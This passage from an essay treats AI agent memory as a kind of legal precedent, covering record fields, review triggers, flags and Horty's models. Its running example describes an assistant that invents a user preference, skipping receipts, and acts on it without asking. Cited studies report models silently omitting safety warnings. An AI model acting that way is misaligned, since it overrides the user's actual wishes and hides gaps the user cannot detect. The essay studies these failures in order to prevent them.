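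But an example does not show which of its features matter. In another of Hart's examples, a father takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave, and the son cannot tell from this alone what to copy. Similarly, the exception for the taxi fare does not show whether the small sum, the missing receipt or the deadline justified it. Sunstein concedes that any two cases are both alike and different in infinitely many ways, so reasoning by analogy needs criteria that it cannot produce itself.

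Caputo likewise objects that in case-based alignment, experts choose the features in advance and nobody can fully predict how the model will extend the cases. Caputo, who has since begun working with these researchers, proposes that people choose general principles and then give them content by judging examples of how a model would apply them. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a shorter paper on the same idea, leaves open which decisions should become precedents and how much weight they should have. The builder of an agent with memory has to answer both questions.

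### Should the agent store the case or the rule?

The bookkeeping assistant stored a rule but didn't keep the case behind it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to store the case instead of the rule.

A bad rule can come back after someone deletes it. Suppose the assistant follows its note and enters a laptop, a monitor and a train ticket without asking for receipts. The freelancer finds the note and deletes it. When the assistant next looks through its history for lessons, it sees a run of purchases with no questions about receipts and infers the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. It differs from experience-following, in which an agent copies an old output, because the error returns in a newly written rule.

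They split the risk into three probabilities each time the agent writes a rule. The history it reads includes work done under a bad rule with probability *q*. Given such a history, the new rule is also bad with probability α. The agent then saves that bad rule with probability η. The chance that all three happen is

*q* × α × η

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, this comes to 18%. The formula separates the places where a builder can intervene, though it doesn't prove that errors build up over time. Keeping affected work out of the history lowers *q*, and checking new rules before saving them lowers η. Deleting the old rule still leaves the work done under it in the history.

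Wang and colleagues' own design, Anti-Persistence, brings η to zero by never saving a derived rule. The agent keeps a step-by-step record of each task and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it retrieves similar records and either uses them as they are or turns them into temporary guidance. This guidance can be action patterns or a plan based on past successes, or a list of mistakes from past failures. After the task, the agent discards the guidance and keeps the new record.

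To choose between these four methods, the agent looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each method a score:

score = *r* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *r* is the method's average reward on those tasks, weighted toward the more similar and more recent ones, with a small deduction for extra calls to the model. *N* is the number of tasks the agent looked up, *n* is how many of them used the method, and *c*, normally 0.5, sets how strongly the agent favors methods it has seldom tried. In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. Two of ten similar tasks used a list of mistakes, with an average reward of 0.65, so that method gets the highest score, 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. The agent reads about three failures, including an attempt to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. It writes three rules, follows them, and then discards them.

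Wang and colleagues tested the design with three open-weight models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then faced new tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives the percentage of new tasks each agent succeeded at, averaged over three runs. Reflexion is an older method in which an agent writes reflections on its attempts.

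| Model and test | Records only | Rules only | Both | Anti-Persistence | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 47.3 |
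| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 | 44.5 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine rows and averaged 59.9%, against 53.5% for records only and about 49% for either design that saved rules. Both losses were with Gemma. On ALFWorld, Reflexion beat it by less than a point, or about one task out of 134. On ScienceWorld, storing both records and rules beat it by about two points, which could easily be chance, since Anti-Persistence's result there varied a lot between runs. Still, its average lead over storing both was under one point with Gemma, which was the strongest of the three models when none had memory, so the advantage may be small for more capable models.

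A narrower test isolates the effect of saving rules by comparing two versions of the agent that wrote guidance in the same way. One threw the guidance away, and the other saved it for later tasks. Throwing it away was better in all four settings. The gain was 28 points for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, and three and seven points for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Rebuilding guidance did not need more model calls either, averaging about 9.3 per task against 9.5 for records only.

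These tests give good evidence that saved rules did harm, but only suggestive evidence of the loop, in which harmful rules lead to more harmful rules. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the success rate of tasks that retrieved it was at least five points lower than that of tasks that did not. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. But flagged rules may simply belong to harder kinds of task, and the results don't include group sizes.

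Saved rules can help when they are correct. On 30 tasks in simulated apps, correct rules supplied by the researchers raised success from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it only to 20%. But it is hard to know which rules are correct. On WebShop, the researchers had GPT-5.5 approve each rule before an agent saved it. This raised the success of an agent that relied on saved rules from 38.7% to 46%, but adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56% to 44%.

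These tests show at once whether a task succeeded, whereas the freelancer may not learn for years whether skipping a receipt was a mistake. The selection method needs that immediate signal, so only the storage principle transfers easily to an agent working for a user. The user also wants predictability, but a rule that exists for only one task can come out differently next month, and the user never gets a chance to read or correct it.

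A reasonable compromise is for the agent to store its own decisions as cases and save a general rule only when the user has stated or confirmed it. Such a rule is more like legislation than case law, and its authority comes from the user.

### What a record should contain

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. If a user orders oat milk "for this delivery only", the scope field keeps that order from affecting later ones. The status can be active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted, which means the user has asked the assistant to stop using the preference, though it may still be true. A trained model writes these entries afresh from the raw history for each request, so this design also avoids carrying derived rules from one task to the next.

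To see whether the fields help, Lu and colleagues trained another version that wrote plain sentences. On 5,000 questions about simulated users, the fields raised accuracy only slightly, by 1.3 points with one answering model and 1.9 with another. In ten short test conversations where a user retracted a preference, the version with fields recorded the retraction every time and the plain version never did. Yet the two answering models got only one and two of the ten questions right when given the correctly marked records. One of them also had trouble with scope, answering only two of ten questions correctly when a preference applied only with a partner and the user was alone.

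A model may overlook a correct label, so where possible, the software around the model should read the scope and status fields and leave out records that do not apply.

A precedent also needs fields that a preference does not, so that a later reader can tell whether a new case is similar. The table shows such a record for the taxi fare.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | Taxi fare of $18; receipt missing; filing deadline the same evening |
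| Reason | Small sum, and no time to look for the receipt |
| Outcome | Assistant entered the deduction without a receipt |
| Who decided | Assistant, as a one-off accommodation; the freelancer asked for the deduction and said nothing about receipts in general |
| Provenance | Conversation of April 15, messages 12 to 15 |
| Scope | This fare only |
| Review date | April 22: ask whether the receipt has turned up |
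| Status | Active |

The agent should record a few more facts than its reason relies on, because it may be wrong about which ones matter. It should write the reason when it makes the decision, before later cases make the decision look like part of a policy. The record needs separate fields for who made the decision and where the information came from. The original note came from a real conversation, so a link to that conversation would have made the note look sound, even though the freelancer never expressed the wish it recorded.

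A recorded decision should have a narrow scope unless the user says otherwise, and that scope has to be set deliberately. When Lu and colleagues built training examples from users' stated preferences, they gave every such preference the scope "always". That may suit a dislike of jazz, but it would turn the decision about the taxi fare back into a policy.

Even a sound instruction needs a review date. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful research on AI and education then moved to preprints and white papers, which the instruction, saved as one line in a memory file, filtered out for months. Nothing looked broken because the only symptom was missing papers.

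Eight fields are too many for every small choice. Illingworth also mentions an Anthropic report in which two models played Pokémon Red. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. The number of files may not explain the gap, since the models were different, but the result is still a reason to keep fewer records. A full record is worth writing when the agent makes an exception, settles an ambiguity or gets an answer from the user, and other choices can go in an ordinary log.

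### Ranking the records

Records also need different weights. When two records conflict, the agent should prefer the one higher in this table, or the more recent one if both belong to the same row.

| Origin of the record | Example | Weight in later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit user instruction | The freelancer writes "don't ask about fares under $20" | Follow it until the user changes it |
| Confirmed preference | The assistant proposes booking subscriptions as office costs, and the freelancer agrees | Follow it as far as the user's agreement went |
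| Agent's inference | The freelancer seems to prefer questions in one batch | Use it where a mistake would be cheap, and otherwise ask |
| One-off accommodation | The taxi fare | None |

An inference should not move up the table through repetition alone. If the assistant skips twenty receipts and the freelancer says nothing, the freelancer may not have noticed. The agent has to ask a specific question and get an answer before it promotes an inference. A current request outranks every stored record, and the operator's rules and the law limit both.

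OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a similar way. The 2025 version separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. A user can override a user-level principle with an explicit instruction, while a guideline is a weak default that can give way without one.

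OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds a subsection on how memories and other "contextual evidence" should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. A remembered preference is therefore evidence of what the user wants and carries less weight than an instruction.

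These provisions support ranking inferences well below instructions. An inferred preference could reasonably change a guideline, such as how long an answer should be, but it should not override a user-level principle. One such principle is now that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, so the agent should keep reporting what it has changed even when the user's manner is relaxed. Under a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, the model also should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The assistant made that mistake when it wrote its note about receipts.

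The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but they may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the memory rules, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Decisions that bind only their parties

A record can be worth keeping even if it has no weight, as in the bottom row of the ranking. Courts often issue decisions like this. Federal appeals courts in the United States label most of their opinions "unpublished". Anyone can read these opinions, but they settle only the dispute between the parties and don't bind later courts. This lets judges handle routine cases briefly, without worrying about how each sentence might apply to someone else.

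Under a federal rule in force since 2006, lawyers may cite recent unpublished opinions for whatever persuasive value they have. California, with narrow exceptions, forbids lawyers and courts from citing or relying on unpublished opinions of the state's own appeals courts. The California Supreme Court can also "depublish" an opinion. The result still binds the parties, but the opinion is no longer a precedent, and depublication implies no view on whether the decision was right.

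An agent can likewise narrow a record's scope to the original case. The freelancer's $18 deduction stays in the books, and anyone can still find the reason for it in the record.

The California approach is safer for an agent. A judge can read an unpublished opinion and give it little weight, but a label may not make an agent do the same. The label "for reference only" had a limited effect on Shao and colleagues' agents, and the word "retracted" had little effect on Lu and colleagues' answering models. A one-off record should therefore stay out of the search the agent runs when deciding a new case, but remain available for audits and questions about the original transaction.

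In *Anastasoff v. United States*, a tax refund case, a federal appeals panel held in 2000 that the Constitution does not let courts declare their own decisions non-precedential. The full court vacated the ruling within months because the dispute had ended, and another appeals court rejected its reasoning the next year. It is still reasonable to worry that a court that can label any decision a one-off could treat similar cases differently without explaining why. An agent could likewise excuse a missing receipt every week and call it an exception each time. It should count its one-off exceptions and ask the user for a rule once the same kind has come up a few times.

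## Finding stored decisions that need review

A good record is useful only if something prompts the agent to look at it again. Each time, the freelancer asked the assistant to enter an expense, which gave it no reason to check where its habit of skipping receipts had come from.

### Why bad precedents go unnoticed

*The Path Dependence of the Law* (Gillette, 2000) suggests that precedent makes it harder to detect when conditions have changed. A judge who sees nothing new in a case can follow the old rule without justifying it again, even though justifying it might have revealed the change. Similarly, an agent that retrieves "user does not want to be asked for receipts" already has an answer, so it can act without reconsidering whether that answer still holds.

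An agent depends on its user to report a bad stored decision, and users can report only the problems they notice. Courts have an advantage here because they hear from people harmed by an outdated rule.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured how often a stored preference leads a model to leave out information the user needs, and whether the answer gives any sign that something is missing. The test has 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. In one, a user with a portable generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain, and a good answer must warn about carbon monoxide. Five models answered each question with only basic facts about the user in memory, and then with something added. The table shows the percentage of answers that left out at least one critical point.

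| Model | Basic facts only | User prefers short, simple answers | Model's own notes on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 64 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 23 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 27 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 14 | 9 |

The notes in the last column came from an earlier chat on another subject, such as organizing a garage, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually recorded this as a general trait. Having any earlier chat accounts for part of the increase in that column. Only DeepSeek clearly omitted more after this chat than after the same chat without the remark.

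Most of the omissions were silent. Depending on the model, 78–96% of the answers that left something out gave no sign of it when the user had stated the preference, and 75–94% gave none when the model had written its own notes. Two other models graded the answers and often disagreed about whether an answer acknowledged an omission, so Cahyono counted an omission as silent only if neither grader saw an acknowledgment. The study doesn't show that the omissions harmed anyone. When a model played the user and made a plan from each answer, its plans were hardly worse with the stored preference. But a user who never sees a warning won't know to complain that it's missing, just as the freelancer never saw the question about receipts.

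### Changes that users imply but do not announce

Users often mention a change without connecting it to anything the agent has stored. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the agent's next suggestion about commuting. In other cases the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

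Chao and colleagues built 400 such conflicts into long chat histories and asked three kinds of question about each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, did best among the models without a separate memory system. The table shows the percentage of its responses that were correct.

| Kind of question | Same fact changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92 | 69 |
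| Built on the old fact: "Since the user cycles daily, plan the bike's maintenance" | 30 | 14 |
| Practical: "Suggest a commute for this week" | 71 | 55 |

Its average was 55.2%. The middle row is the most worrying for precedents, because users build old decisions into their requests. A freelancer who writes "enter the laptop, no receipt needed as usual" is stating the assistant's bad precedent as a fact.

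Separate memory systems mostly did worse, although they ran on GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. Chao and colleagues examined one of them, LightMem, and found that when new evidence arrived, its search retrieved the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases. The system flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update, and the rest stayed in memory alongside the new ones.

Their own prototype, CUPMem, reviews old entries whenever new evidence comes in. It checks entries on the same subject and on subjects the change might affect, so news that the user has moved also prompts a review of their commute. For each entry, the model decides whether to keep it, retire it, replace it or mark the answer as unknown. With the same model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On practical requests, though, CUPMem scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. An agent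 that reviews old entries as it saves new ones finds many more that are outdated, but it still has to act on what it finds.

### Old values compete with the current one

When an agent reviews a stored decision, loading everything its memory holds on the subject can make it harder to tell which information is current. For *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes a preference about meals, music or learning style, and then asked models for the current preference. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, fell from 47.1% with one old value in the dialogue to 31.7% with six.

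The wording of the dialogues partly explains the low starting point. In half of them, the user later says they are "still thinking about" an old choice, which a reader could take as a change of mind. When the researchers reworded this to say that the old choice was no longer current, accuracy on those dialogues rose from 12.3% to 62.5%. GPT-4o went from 79.7% to 98.5%.

Guo and colleagues explain the effect of extra values with a simplified model, in which the chance of giving a value equals the share of attention that it receives. If the current value has attention score *s*₀, the *k* old values have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, and *T* is a constant, then

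P(current) = exp(*s*₀/*T*) / [exp(*s*₀/*T*) + exp(*s*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*s*ₖ/*T*)]

Each old value adds a term to the denominator. If all the scores are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 1/2 with one old value and 1/7 with six, even though the current value is still in the context. Qwen did better than 1/7, so its scores were not equal, but measurements inside the model fit the general idea. When Qwen answered with an old value, a simple classifier reading its internal state still gave the current value an average probability of about 85%.

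Stronger models handle far more repetition. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly in a test with 256 old values. But they can still fail when updates depend on one another. On logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol found the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, but both got all 40 right when given a summary of the current state instead. A reviewing agent should therefore start from a short summary of the decisions in force, ideally one that software compiles from dated records, and read the history only to answer a specific question.

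### Which memories do agents choose to check?

An agent with hundreds of records can't recheck them all before it acts. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied which records agents choose to recheck. In the main scenario, an agent has to respond to a business's declining figures. It inherits six one-line memories, each linked to a source record, and can open only two of the records.

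One memory, based on a source from day 31, is that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. A newer record from day 68 withdraws the ban, but the memory is not updated. The agent chooses its two checks on day 76. On day 79 a competitor cuts prices for a second time, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent has to decide whether to use it. If it checked the discount memory, it has seen both the original source and the newer record.

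Six models checked a memory containing a ban and a bad result in only 20% of episodes in the first run and 23% in a second run with new wording. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban and the bad result with neutral text, the models checked the same memory in 67% and 73% of episodes. Agents apparently check a memory less often when it reads as settled, even when it rules out an option they are about to consider.

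When the ban was out of date, the agents still followed it in 77.3% of episodes in the first run and 74.7% in the second. The figure was also 74.7% in a different scenario, about a supplier with a record of late deliveries. In the first two runs, the agents followed the newer record in all 69 episodes where they chose to check the ban, but in only 3 of the other 231.

Nakayashiki then made one of the agent's two choices for it, opening the record behind the ban. Decisions that matched the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points. The gain was 73 points in the second run. In the supplier scenario it was 61 points, or 73 after Nakayashiki corrected an inconsistent deadline in the text. Ten more models gained 62 points on average. When the ban was still valid, the same change made almost no difference, so the agents were responding to what the record contained.

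A real agent doesn't know in advance which memory is out of date, so Nakayashiki also tried simple rules for choosing which memories to review. In a store where three of the six memories stated a limit, one added sentence told the agent to prefer memories that limit an action it was considering. The number of decisions that matched the newer record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. Telling the agent to prefer its oldest memories changed nothing, and showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory had no clear effect.

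The perfect score overstates how well the rule finds outdated memories, because the outdated memory happened to be a limit on the most tempting action. The rule leads an agent to memories that matter to the decision, which may not be the outdated ones. When the agent could make only one check, the rule led it to the outdated limit 44% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three.

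The limit on how many items agents could check was also part of the problem. In the original store without the added sentence, agents checked the ban in 5%, 17%, 42% and 89% of episodes as the number of checks allowed rose from one to four. Random choice would give 17%, 33%, 50% and 67%. The study used six-item memories in two scripted settings, and it does not measure how often real memories go out of date. Behavior also varied between models and between runs. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to check the ban in 24% of episodes in the first run and 64% in a later one.

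### What should trigger a review

Neither users nor agents reliably notice a bad precedent, so a builder should set conditions that automatically trigger a review. The table applies five such conditions to the freelancer's accounts.

| Trigger | Condition | In the freelancer's case |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | Something bears on the facts or reason behind the decision | The taxi receipt turns up in a coat pocket |
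| Changed rule | The user, the operator or the law changes a relevant rule | A new accountant wants a receipt for everything |
| High stakes | The new case is much larger, or harder to undo, than the old one | A laptop costs $1,800, a hundred times the taxi fare |
| Repeated use | The agent is about to rely on the decision for the third time | A third expense would go in without a question |
| Expiry | The review date arrives | April 22, a week after the fare |

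Software can check the last three triggers by comparing sums, counts and dates. The first two need a model's judgment, and the STALE results suggest that models will miss many such cases, so an agent shouldn't rely on those two alone.

If the assistant had stored the full record of the taxi fare, it would have asked about the receipt on April 22. The original one-line note had no sum or date, so neither the laptop's price nor the calendar could have prompted a review. A count of how often the assistant used the note would still have stopped the habit at the third expense.

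The repeated-use trigger has the agent review a stored decision after applying it three times, whereas a precedent usually looks more secure each time it is applied. The threshold of three is arbitrary. It suits tax records, but a builder could set it at fifty for date formats or leave the trigger out.

Expiry should depend on where a record came from. *CLEAR* (2026), a design for recommendation systems, lets an inferred interest lapse when the user's behavior no longer supports it, but keeps a stated interest until the user changes it. An agent could do the same, though stated instructions would keep their review dates. Only the user's own actions should count as support, because otherwise the assistant would renew its note about receipts every time it didn't ask for one.

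### Spending a limited number of checks

Triggers can easily produce more reviews than an agent can carry out or a user will tolerate. The easiest check is to open the source conversation. For the note about receipts, that would have shown that the freelancer never expressed the wish. The agent should ask the user only if the conversation doesn't settle the matter.

To decide what to check first, the agent can estimate the harm that a check might prevent:

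priority = *p* × *h* × *n*

Here *p* is the chance that the record is wrong, *h* is the harm done each time the agent wrongly follows it, and *n* is the number of times the agent expects to use it before the next review. With invented figures, the note about receipts scores 0.3 × $40 × 10 = $120, and the practice of booking subscriptions as office costs scores 0.1 × $5 × 12 = $6.

The estimate of *p* is the least reliable part of the score because agents tend to treat records that look settled as safe. In this example, though, even a large underestimate wouldn't change the order. If the agent put the chance that the note was wrong at only 3%, the note would still score $12 and come first. A minimum value for *p*, such as 5%, would keep the agent from ruling out any record completely.

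Nakayashiki's sentence about limits is a rough version of the same idea, as it leads the agent to records that could change what it does next. An agent following it would probably find "user does not want to be asked for receipts", which limits the assistant's questions, but could miss the same mistake recorded as "receipts are optional". A broader instruction would be to check any record that, if wrong, would change the agent's action, though these experiments did not test that wording.

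An agent can also occasionally check a random record, which may catch errors that the estimates miss. This is slow, because with 60 records and one random check a month, each record is checked once every five years on average.

For a high-stakes decision, the agent can first work out what it would do without the stored record. Cahyono tested a method like this on users whose memory described them as anxious and fond of short answers, and who also asked the model to keep it simple. The model first listed the points the user had to know, without seeing that description, and then wrote a short answer that included them. This took one extra call and reduced the share of answers with a critical gap from 68% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An instruction never to leave out important information reduced it only to 58% and 31%.

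For the laptop, an assistant without its note would probably ask for the receipt. The difference between the two results is a reason to check the note, but it doesn't prove the note is wrong, since a valid preference is supposed to change what the agent does.

### Flags modeled on legal citators

After a check, the agent needs a way to pass on the result. Lawyers use citators for this, services that track how later courts have treated a decision. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes how editors at the three main American citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, read new judgments and attach labels and colored flags to the older cases those judgments cite. The paper sorts 16 of these labels into five groups, which adapt fairly well to an agent's memory.

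| Citator group | Flag on a memory record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | No longer in force | The freelancer says "always ask me for receipts" |
| Criticized or questioned | In doubt; check before use | The source conversation contains no such wish |
| Limited or distinguished | Covers only some cases | The exception for the taxi fare does not cover a laptop |
| Conflict noted | Another record disagrees | One note says to skip receipts and another says to keep them |
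| Neutral | Checked, with no problem found | The freelancer confirms how to book subscriptions |

Citators make many mistakes, even with professional editors. Paul Hellyer examined 357 citations that at least one of three services (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) had marked as negative. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) reports that all three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of them. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. These rates apply only to flagged citations, not to citations in general. One service gave too mild a label to three of the four cases in the sample that the US Supreme Court had overruled. Hellyer also found that one wrong label could lead to others.

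Language models are not obviously better at this. Demir and Canbaz tested four of them on 239 citations from Hellyer's data. The best results were 79.1% with the five groups and 67.7% with the finer labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best with the five groups, recognized 70% of the invalidated cases. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a builder should still expect some wrong flags. A flag should therefore link to its evidence, and a consequential decision should rest on that evidence.

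Few labels are probably better than many, because the models did worse with the finer ones. The labels should also have fixed meanings. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) found that Shepard's, which arranges its labels in a fixed hierarchy, had slightly more accurate descriptions than KeyCite, which has no such hierarchy.

A missing flag can mislead too. In a comparison by LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's, KeyCite left 77.3% of 1,000 cases unflagged, while Shepard's marked nearly all of them. If a memory record has no flag, a reader can't tell whether the agent found nothing wrong or never checked. Each record should therefore show the date of its last check, or "never checked" if there hasn't been one.

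## Departing from a precedent in a single case

A stored decision can pass every check and still be a poor guide to the next case. Excusing a missing receipt for an $18 taxi fare may have been sensible, but that is little reason to excuse one for a laptop. When a new case differs in a way that matters, courts distinguish it, meaning they decline to apply the precedent but leave it in force.

### How distinguishing works

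The judge first checks whether every reason in the precedent's holding is present in the new case. If one is missing, the precedent does not govern the case. If all are present, the judge must follow the precedent unless the case has a new fact that counts against the same outcome. A judge who finds such a fact may depart from the precedent, but must give the fact as a reason.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described this as amending a rule within two limits. The later court may add conditions to the earlier rule but not drop any, and the amended rule must still give the same outcome in the earlier case. Suppose the taxi decision set the rule "enter a small expense without a receipt when a deadline is hours away", and the fare appeared on the freelancer's card statement. The assistant could add "unless there is no other record of the payment", because the amended rule would still cover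 that fare, but not "unless the expense is a taxi fare", which would exclude it.

The philosopher John Horty prefers to describe the same practice as ranking reasons. His *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) sets out two models of precedent that look different and proves that they are equivalent. This equivalence helps developers, because software can compare two lists of reasons much more easily than it can amend a sentence.

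### Horty's reason model

Horty's reason model describes a case by its factors, which are facts that each favor one side. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the model with trade secret disputes. In one, the defendant got the secret by deceiving its owner, and the owner had taken security measures. Both facts favor the owner. But the information was also available elsewhere, and the owner had disclosed it to outsiders. Those facts favor the defendant. The court finds for the owner because of the deception.

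A precedent in this model has three parts, (*s*, *X*, *x*). The set *s* contains all the factors in the case, *x* is the outcome, and *X* is the reason, which consists of some or all of the factors that favor the winner. Let *C* be the factors in *s* that favor the loser. By deciding as it did, the court ranked *X* above *C*. More generally,

*Y* > *Z* whenever *Y* includes all of *X* and *Z* includes nothing outside *C*.

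So a stronger version of the winning reason also outweighs a weaker version of the losing one. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks some reason *Y* above another reason *Z* and also ranks *Z* above *Y*. A new decision respects precedent if adding it keeps the collection consistent.

In the trade-secrets case, the court ranked deception above availability and disclosure together. If a later case involves deception, security measures and availability, the court must find for the owner. If the defendant instead bribed an employee, and anyone could have reverse-engineered the product, the court is free to decide either way, because this precedent does not rank those two factors against each other.

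In Horty's result model, the reason the judge gave is replaced by all the factors on the winner's side. The precedent then shows only that deception and security measures together outweigh the other two factors. It binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side, with all the same favorable factors and no new opposing ones. An owner who was deceived but had taken no security measures would have to win under the reason model, but could lose under the result model.

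A stated reason makes a precedent apply to more cases, and a careless reason can make it apply to too many. If an agent has the facts of an old decision but not the reason, it can use the result model, which is the more cautious guess.

### The taxi fare as a precedent

A one-off accommodation should have no weight in later cases, so suppose instead that the freelancer had told the assistant to do the same if this happened again. Two factors favored entering the fare without a receipt: the amount was small, and the deadline was that evening. One factor counted against it, because the freelancer was claiming the fare as a tax deduction and the tax office might ask for evidence. The assistant relied on the first two factors, which gives the ranking

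{small amount, deadline} > {deduction}

The table applies this precedent to three later deductions without receipts and compares it with the one-line note "user does not want to be asked for receipts".

| New expense | Factors for skipping the receipt | Factors against | With the full record | With the one-line note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fee, hours before a deadline | Small amount, deadline | Deduction | Must skip it | Skips it |
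| Parking fee in a quiet week | Small amount | Deduction | Free to ask | Skips it |
| Taxi fare paid in cash, hours before a deadline | Small amount, deadline | Deduction, no other record of the payment | May distinguish and ask | Skips it |

If the agent asks for a receipt for the parking fee near a deadline, it ranks the deduction above the small amount and the deadline together, which contradicts the precedent. In the quiet week there is no deadline, so only the small amount remains from the original reason, and the agent can ask for the receipt or not without contradicting the precedent.

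Both of the original reasons, the small amount and the deadline, apply to the cash fare. But the cash fare has no other record, a factor the assistant has never weighed because the first fare was on a card statement. The assistant may ask for the receipt if it gives the missing record as a reason. If its only reason is that the expense is a deduction, it contradicts the precedent, even though it asks the freelancer the same question. When the assistant distinguishes the case properly, it ranks the missing record above the small amount and the deadline, and the next cash fare with the same factors gets the same answer.

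The one-line note gives no reason for the decision, so it applies to all three expenses and to the laptop. In Horty's terms, its reason is an empty set of factors, which every case contains. The note also lists no opposing factors, so the assistant can't tell that the missing card record is new. Without any recorded factors to compare, the assistant can't distinguish any case from the one in the note.

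Horty's model shows when the assistant is free to decide, but not what it should then do. In the quiet week, the assistant should probably ask, since asking takes the freelancer a few seconds. Someone also has to choose the model's factors and decide what counts as "small". An $18 fare is clearly small and an $1,800 laptop clearly isn't, but a $60 dinner is harder to classify. Researchers have developed versions that replace yes-or-no factors with scales such as an amount of money. A simple rule for an agent is to treat the precedent as covering amounts up to the original $18 and to ask about anything larger.

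### Narrowing, and overruling by stealth

Narrowing goes further than distinguishing, because the best reading of the precedent does cover the new case. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the US Supreme Court required police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. In *New York v. Quarles* (1984), officers had asked a handcuffed suspect where a gun was before giving the warning. The court allowed the answer as evidence, creating a public safety exception that was not in *Miranda*.

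At the extreme, a court confines a precedent to its facts, so that it governs only cases almost identical to the original. In Horty's terms, the later court does this by adding factors to the earlier court's reason. Once it has added every factor that favored the winner, the reason model becomes the result model. If it also adds incidental details, such as the date or the taxi company, the precedent no longer governs any new case.

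Critics call this kind of narrowing "stealth overruling". A court that overrules a precedent has to explain why the old decision was wrong and why the change is worth the disruption. It can avoid explaining either by narrowing the precedent to nothing, but this leaves people unsure what the law is. Re, who defends narrowing, replies that judges usually do it openly, that the precedent still governs other cases, and that the practice is legitimate when the narrower reading is reasonable. On that view *Quarles* is fairly easy to defend, since police still have to give the warning in ordinary questioning. The reply doesn't work for a precedent that a court has confined to its facts, because that precedent no longer governs other cases.

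The critics' objection is stronger against an agent than against a court, because judges publish their exceptions, whereas an agent can stop following a stored rule while the user still sees it in the memory summary. A freelancer who reads "skip receipts for small expenses near a deadline" will rely on the assistant to do that, even if it has been asking for receipts for months because each expense was slightly different.

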